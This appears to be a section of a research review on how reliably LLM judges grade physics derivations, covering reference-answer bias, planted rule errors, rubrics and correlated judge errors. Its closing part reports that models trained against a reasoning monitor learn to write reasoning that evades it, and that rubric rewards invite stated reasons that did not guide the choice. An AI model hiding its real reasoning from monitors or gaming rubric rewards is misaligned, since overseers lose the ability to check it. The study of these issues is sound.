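Eight judge models then looked for the first false step in each solution. They ranged from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, to Anthropic's Fable 5. The judges first saw only the problem and the solution. In another condition they also saw the reference answer, a statement that it was correct, and a warning that a right answer can follow a false step. The table gives the average share of solutions the judges flagged as containing an error, calculated from the study's averages.

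| Solutions | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83) | about 65% | about 95% |
| Right answer with a false step (24) | about 52% | about 44% |
| Clean (130) | about 35% | about 24% |

Giving judges the reference answer raised error detection by 29.9 percentage points when the solution's final answer was wrong. When the final answer was right, detection fell by 8.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0, so there is no evidence of a gain. One would expect this pattern if the judges were comparing final answers, which reveals an error only when the answers differ.

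An overall score can hide this. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the flawed solutions that a judge flags and the clean ones that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The reference answer raised the judges' average from 0.637 to 0.796. But a rule that never reads the derivation, and flags a solution only if its answer differs from the reference, does better still. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and passes all 130 clean ones, which gives

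(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888.

The rule misses all 24 errors behind right answers, but it would still rank above the average judge in a test of graders that reports only balanced accuracy.

For solutions with right answers, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. Seeing the reference made the judges more likely to pass a solution, so they accepted more solutions with sound reasoning but also more with flawed reasoning.

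The judges behind these averages differed widely. Without the reference answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5 percent of all solutions, so it caught nearly every flawed solution but also rejected nearly every clean one. Fable 5 flagged 73 percent of flawed solutions and only 4 percent of clean ones. When the final answer was wrong, giving the judges the reference answer nearly eliminated such differences. Qwen3-32B had been close to guessing without the reference answer, but with it caught 96 percent of wrong-answer solutions, compared with 99 percent for Fable 5.

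The judges did poorly on the 24 flawed solutions partly because the study's labels count a false claim as an error even if the solver later corrected it. Many teachers would also pass a solution whose only false claim was later corrected. The judges flagged the two solutions with an essential error 88 percent of the time without the reference answer and 56 percent of the time with it, but two solutions are far too few for a general conclusion.

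Noticing that a solution contains an error is easier than locating the error. The judges identified the exact first false step in 26 percent of flawed solutions without the reference answer and in 38 percent with it. The reference answer also increased the share of flawed solutions in which the judge flagged a step after the first false one, from 21 to 35 percent, which might happen if judges worked backwards from the conclusion. A grader who flags a later step could deduct marks for the algebra when the error was in the choice of theory. Showing the judges one step at a time, with later steps and the reference answer hidden, lowered the share of exact matches to 20 percent.

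### Swapping the reference answer

The comparison between right and wrong answers uses different solutions, which might differ in other ways. In an experiment with seven of the judges, the researchers therefore kept each solution fixed and changed only the reference answer.

In one test, judges graded 82 solutions with wrong answers after being told that each solution's wrong answer was correct. They flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they saw no reference answer, so the harm did not come only from losing the true answer's help. In 177 instances, a judge had already found the exact first false step without a reference. Judges passed the solution in only 2 of these instances when shown the true answer, but in 98 when shown the false one.

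The reverse swap paired 50 clean solutions with wrong reference answers, each taken from another model's solution to the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 percent of the new flags, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the derivation, although no step there was labeled as wrong. So a judge's criticism of a particular step is weak evidence that it checked that step, at least when the judge has seen an answer that disagrees with the solution.

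Stronger judges were no less susceptible to the false reference. Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of the wrong-answer solutions with no reference and 19 percent with the false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84 to 27 percent.

A judge can reasonably rely on a reference answer that the prompt calls correct, but doing so is harmful when that answer is wrong, as it is for some HLE questions. If a solver misapplies the critical damping rule in the *UGPhysics* question discussed earlier and so matches its faulty reference answer, a judge given that answer would probably accept the derivation too.

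Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found that judge models also defer to a supplied solution in ordinary marking. They had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Giving the judges the official solution reduced the average error of their combined marks from 12.7 to 8.3 percent of the marks available. Giving them a deliberately corrupted solution, with an error such as a flipped sign or a value made ten times too large, raised it to 31.6 percent. On the 652 questions where human markers had given full marks, answers lost between about 29 and 60 percent of their marks when the judges had the corrupted solution, depending on the judge.

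One remedy is to have the judge assess the derivation before it sees the reference answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, judges that gave a verdict and then saw the reference identified the faulty step in 42 percent of flawed solutions, the best result of any condition. But seeing the reference still led them to withdraw some correct flags. A benchmark can avoid that loss by using an answer matcher to check the final answer and never showing the reference to the judge. The judge must then be capable enough to assess the derivation without it.

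### A misstated rule with the right numbers

Ordinary solutions that reach the right answer contain few conceptual errors, so it is hard to test whether graders notice such errors. Gull and colleagues had fifteen experts label every step of 300 responses to validate the scoring of *EngTrace*, their benchmark of engineering problems. The experts found 178 incorrect steps in responses with correct answers, and 175 of these were calculation slips.

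The team therefore planted errors in 60 clean responses by changing the rule, criterion or formula stated in one step of each, without changing any digit. In one response, the solver needs the hydraulic radius R of a water channel, which is the area A of the flow's cross-section divided by the length P of the wetted boundary. The original step is R = A/P = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m. The altered step has R = P/A, followed by the same numbers.

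Like the other 59, this altered step passes every check that runs without a judge model, because the division is correct, the value matches the reference derivation, and the final answer is right. The team also showed the altered steps to four judge models, and ran a parallel test with 60 one-digit arithmetic slips:

| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Arithmetic slips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
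| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

GPT-5 and Grok caught the inverted hydraulic radius, but MiMo, the benchmark's own judge, did not. None of the four judges flagged a step that the team had left unchanged, but they missed most of the misstated rules even though their prompt included the reference derivation. MiMo failed to reply in some cases.

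These rates, from 13 to 37 percent, may not apply to wrong-regime derivations. The solver in the altered response writes P/A but still divides the area by the boundary, so a judge could reasonably treat the mismatch as a typing error. A solver who uses Newtonian mechanics for light calculates with the wrong physics, which a judge ought to take more seriously. But that error is also harder to see, because the formula and the algebra agree with each other, and the judge has to notice that neither suits the problem.

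### Do the rubric's criteria matter?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a rubric's criteria help a grader. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, the rubric scorer that Mang and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 0.693 for detecting false positives, which was 0.312 higher than that of a process reward model.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how removing parts of a rubric affects grading. Six configurations of two fairly cheap models answered questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six graded the answers. Lin measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. With the full rubric, the correlation was 0.880 on twelve questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable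 difference (0.888). Removing the official answer too lowered the correlation to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7.4 percent of full marks.

The same may not hold for physics derivations, because Lin's tasks are very different. If it did, a strategy rubric would be wasted effort, since graders could use the official answer instead. Four of Lin's twelve questions are from geography, two each from civics, English and Chinese writing, and one each from chemistry and mathematics. For many such questions, an answer that agrees with the official one is a good answer. In a derivation, a false positive already agrees with the official answer, so that answer cannot help a grader detect it.

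The two studies also measure different things. Lin had no human markers for these answers, so his correlation measures whether judges agree with one another, not whether they are right. The judges would agree perfectly if they all passed the Newtonian derivation because it ends in 2GM/c² and failed every solution that ends in anything else.

I expect these differences explain most of the conflict. The Durham results support this, because the reference answer helped judges only when the solution's answer was wrong.

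They also limit the claim in Lin's title. With the full rubric, his cheap judges gave much the same scores as more expensive ones, and raising a judge's reasoning effort changed its average score by at most 0.6 percent of full marks. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, judges without a reference had to check the physics themselves, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 to 0.844. Lin's last test supports the same limit. When the official answer was removed, judges that reasoned for longer stayed closer to the scores given with the full rubric. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on the mathematics question and one of the civics questions, which they could work out for themselves.

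Mang and colleagues set each scorer's cut-off at the value that gave it the best detection score, which was full marks for both, so the F1 scores may be somewhat optimistic. Their rubric scorer was trained on Gemini's grades, while the step scorer was an existing model that they did not retrain, so the lead of 0.312 does not isolate the effect of the format.

Step scorers also did badly in engineering. Gull and colleagues tested three process reward models. When the best one flagged a step in a solution with a correct final answer, the flag was a false alarm about three times in four. This is a reason to distrust these step scorers outside mathematics, which most of them were trained on, but it isn't evidence that a rubric scorer would do well in physics.

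*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), a study at University College London, gives some support for rubrics in physics. Models graded university physics solutions either with a formal mark scheme or knowing only how many marks were available. Without the scheme, grading was so unreliable that the researchers dropped that condition from later tests. But the scheme contains answers as well as criteria, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Separating them would require the same judges to grade physics solutions with right answers and known errors, once with only the answer, once with only a strategy rubric, and once with both, which none of these studies did.

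### How far graders agree with one another

A test of judges depends on accurate labels, and the two sources of labels in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the physicists and the debating models, often disagreed about the derivations. On the solutions that both covered, they agreed 95.6 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3 percent of the time on whether the derivation contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent by chance.

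The two sources agreed on whether there was any error in 79.3 percent of the 174 solutions they had in common, so they disagreed on about 36. That is more than the 24 right answers with a false step, and the lead author decided the labels of 16 of those 24. The people who made the labels also had access to the reference answer. If it influenced them as it influenced the judges, they may have missed errors behind right answers.

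Human graders alone had similar trouble. In a pilot, six people labelled the same 18 solutions. On average, pairs of graders agreed 93 percent of the time about the final answer, 86 percent about whether there was an error, and 43 percent about the exact step. Counting neighbouring steps as agreement raised the last figure to 64 percent. The task is difficult partly because a mistake can become explicit gradually, so two adjacent steps can both be defensible choices.

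Ambiguous labels explain only some of the judges' failures to find the first false step. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final labels all chose the same step, judges without the reference answer named it 38 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent over all flawed solutions.

The experts who labelled responses for Gull and colleagues agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.966 for final answers and 0.781 for individual steps (1 is perfect agreement). They also judged whether each response's reasoning was sound overall, and these verdicts almost always matched whether the answer was right. This may be harmless, since nearly all the errors behind right answers were calculation slips. But the same pattern would appear if a right answer made the experts more lenient, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is correct.

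Studies of physics marking usually measure how closely a judge's marks match a human's, not whether the judge detects false positives. Yeadon and colleagues also had their judges mark 771 answers to university exam questions without giving them a solution. Each judge's marks had a rank correlation of between 0.61 and 0.69 with those of the people who set the questions. That is fairly good agreement, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, and many were wrong. A judge could rank such answers well by identifying which results were right, just as the rule that compares only final answers got a score of 0.888.

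The human benchmark was also imperfect. Three human markers agreed unanimously 76.7 percent of the time on the school and textbook questions, most of which were worth only one or two marks. On short essays about physics, the average rank correlation between two human markers was 0.054, which is almost no agreement. Derivations fall between the two, and a rubric that includes the quality of an explanation makes grading them more like grading essays.

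Markers can agree in advance on how to score a right answer reached through flawed reasoning. In the study by Donaldson and colleagues, human markers gave no credit for a right value that a model had forced out of flawed steps, and full credit for a valid alternative method. Judge models from late 2025 gave marks closer to the human markers' than earlier judge models, which had tended to give too many marks. But assigning partial credit to flawed or incomplete reasoning remained a problem.

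### Whether a panel of judges solves the problem

Adding a second judge helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Of the four judges that looked for misstated rules, the best caught 37 percent of the planted errors. If the judges' misses were independent, at least one of the four would catch about 75 percent. If the weaker judges caught only errors that the best one also caught, all four together would still catch only 37 percent.

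Evidence from another task suggests that judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two replies. The average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give equally precise evidence about the average error rate is

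n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges. For this panel it comes to about 3.5.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, which would be counted as errors for all three judges.

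The panel that Ren and colleagues used to find shortcuts also had three leading models from different companies, and it caught only 58 percent of the physics shortcuts that experts had confirmed. Hossain and colleagues did not test derivations, so judges of derivations could share more or fewer errors. If they share errors to a similar degree, replacing one leading model with another, or adding a fourth, would probably not help much.

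Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more varied but does not guarantee better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three leading models from different companies had reached 93.3 percent on their own. For physics, a regime pair or a human physicist may be a better addition than another judge model, because the errors of either are less likely to overlap with the panel's.

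### Whether the derivation shows how the model reached its answer

All these graders read the model's written derivation, which may not be how the model reached its answer. The model could recall 2GM/c² from training and then write a relativistic derivation to fit it. If so, even perfect grading would reveal little about how the model chooses a theory.

There is evidence that models can have an answer before they derive it. When Mang and colleagues made a small model answer mathematics problems without working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one of these benchmarks, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4 percent of the time. The model could therefore reach an answer through memory or an informed guess, and its written steps need not show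 this.

Such a route may leave little trace in the written reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark that gives models extra cues and tests whether their written reasoning reveals the effect. The reasoning revealed less when the cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. A remembered answer resembles the first case. DeepSeek's errors in the physics experiments by Ran and colleagues also showed a mismatch between what the model wrote and how it calculated, since calling a formula invalid made it no less likely to use that formula.

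The usual reply is that a derivation can be graded on its own, just as a referee checks whether a proof is valid without asking how its author thought of it. Gull and colleagues similarly check only the response that a model returns and ignore any separate reasoning text. The derivation is the right thing to grade for a student who learns from it or an engineer who adapts it to another case, because a misapplied formula can mislead them whether or not the model relied on it to get the answer.

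The reply works for judging a derivation but is weaker for judging the model. A sound derivation written to fit an answer the model remembered deserves its marks, but it doesn't show that the model would choose the right theory for an unfamiliar problem. Regime pairs and fresh parameters test that more directly because they show how the model responds when the problem changes. For the escape radius, a grader could ask how much the same star bends passing light. A model that remembered only 2GM/c² would then have to use the theory it named.

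Training a model on a grader's verdicts could further weaken the link between its written derivation and how it actually reached the answer. According to earlier work cited in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, models trained against a monitor that reads their reasoning learn to write reasoning that evades it. Using a rubric as a reward creates a similar pressure, since a model can earn points by stating a reason for its theory even if that reason didn't guide its choice. A benchmark that uses rubrics to compare models should therefore keep some problems, and preferably some judges, out of training.
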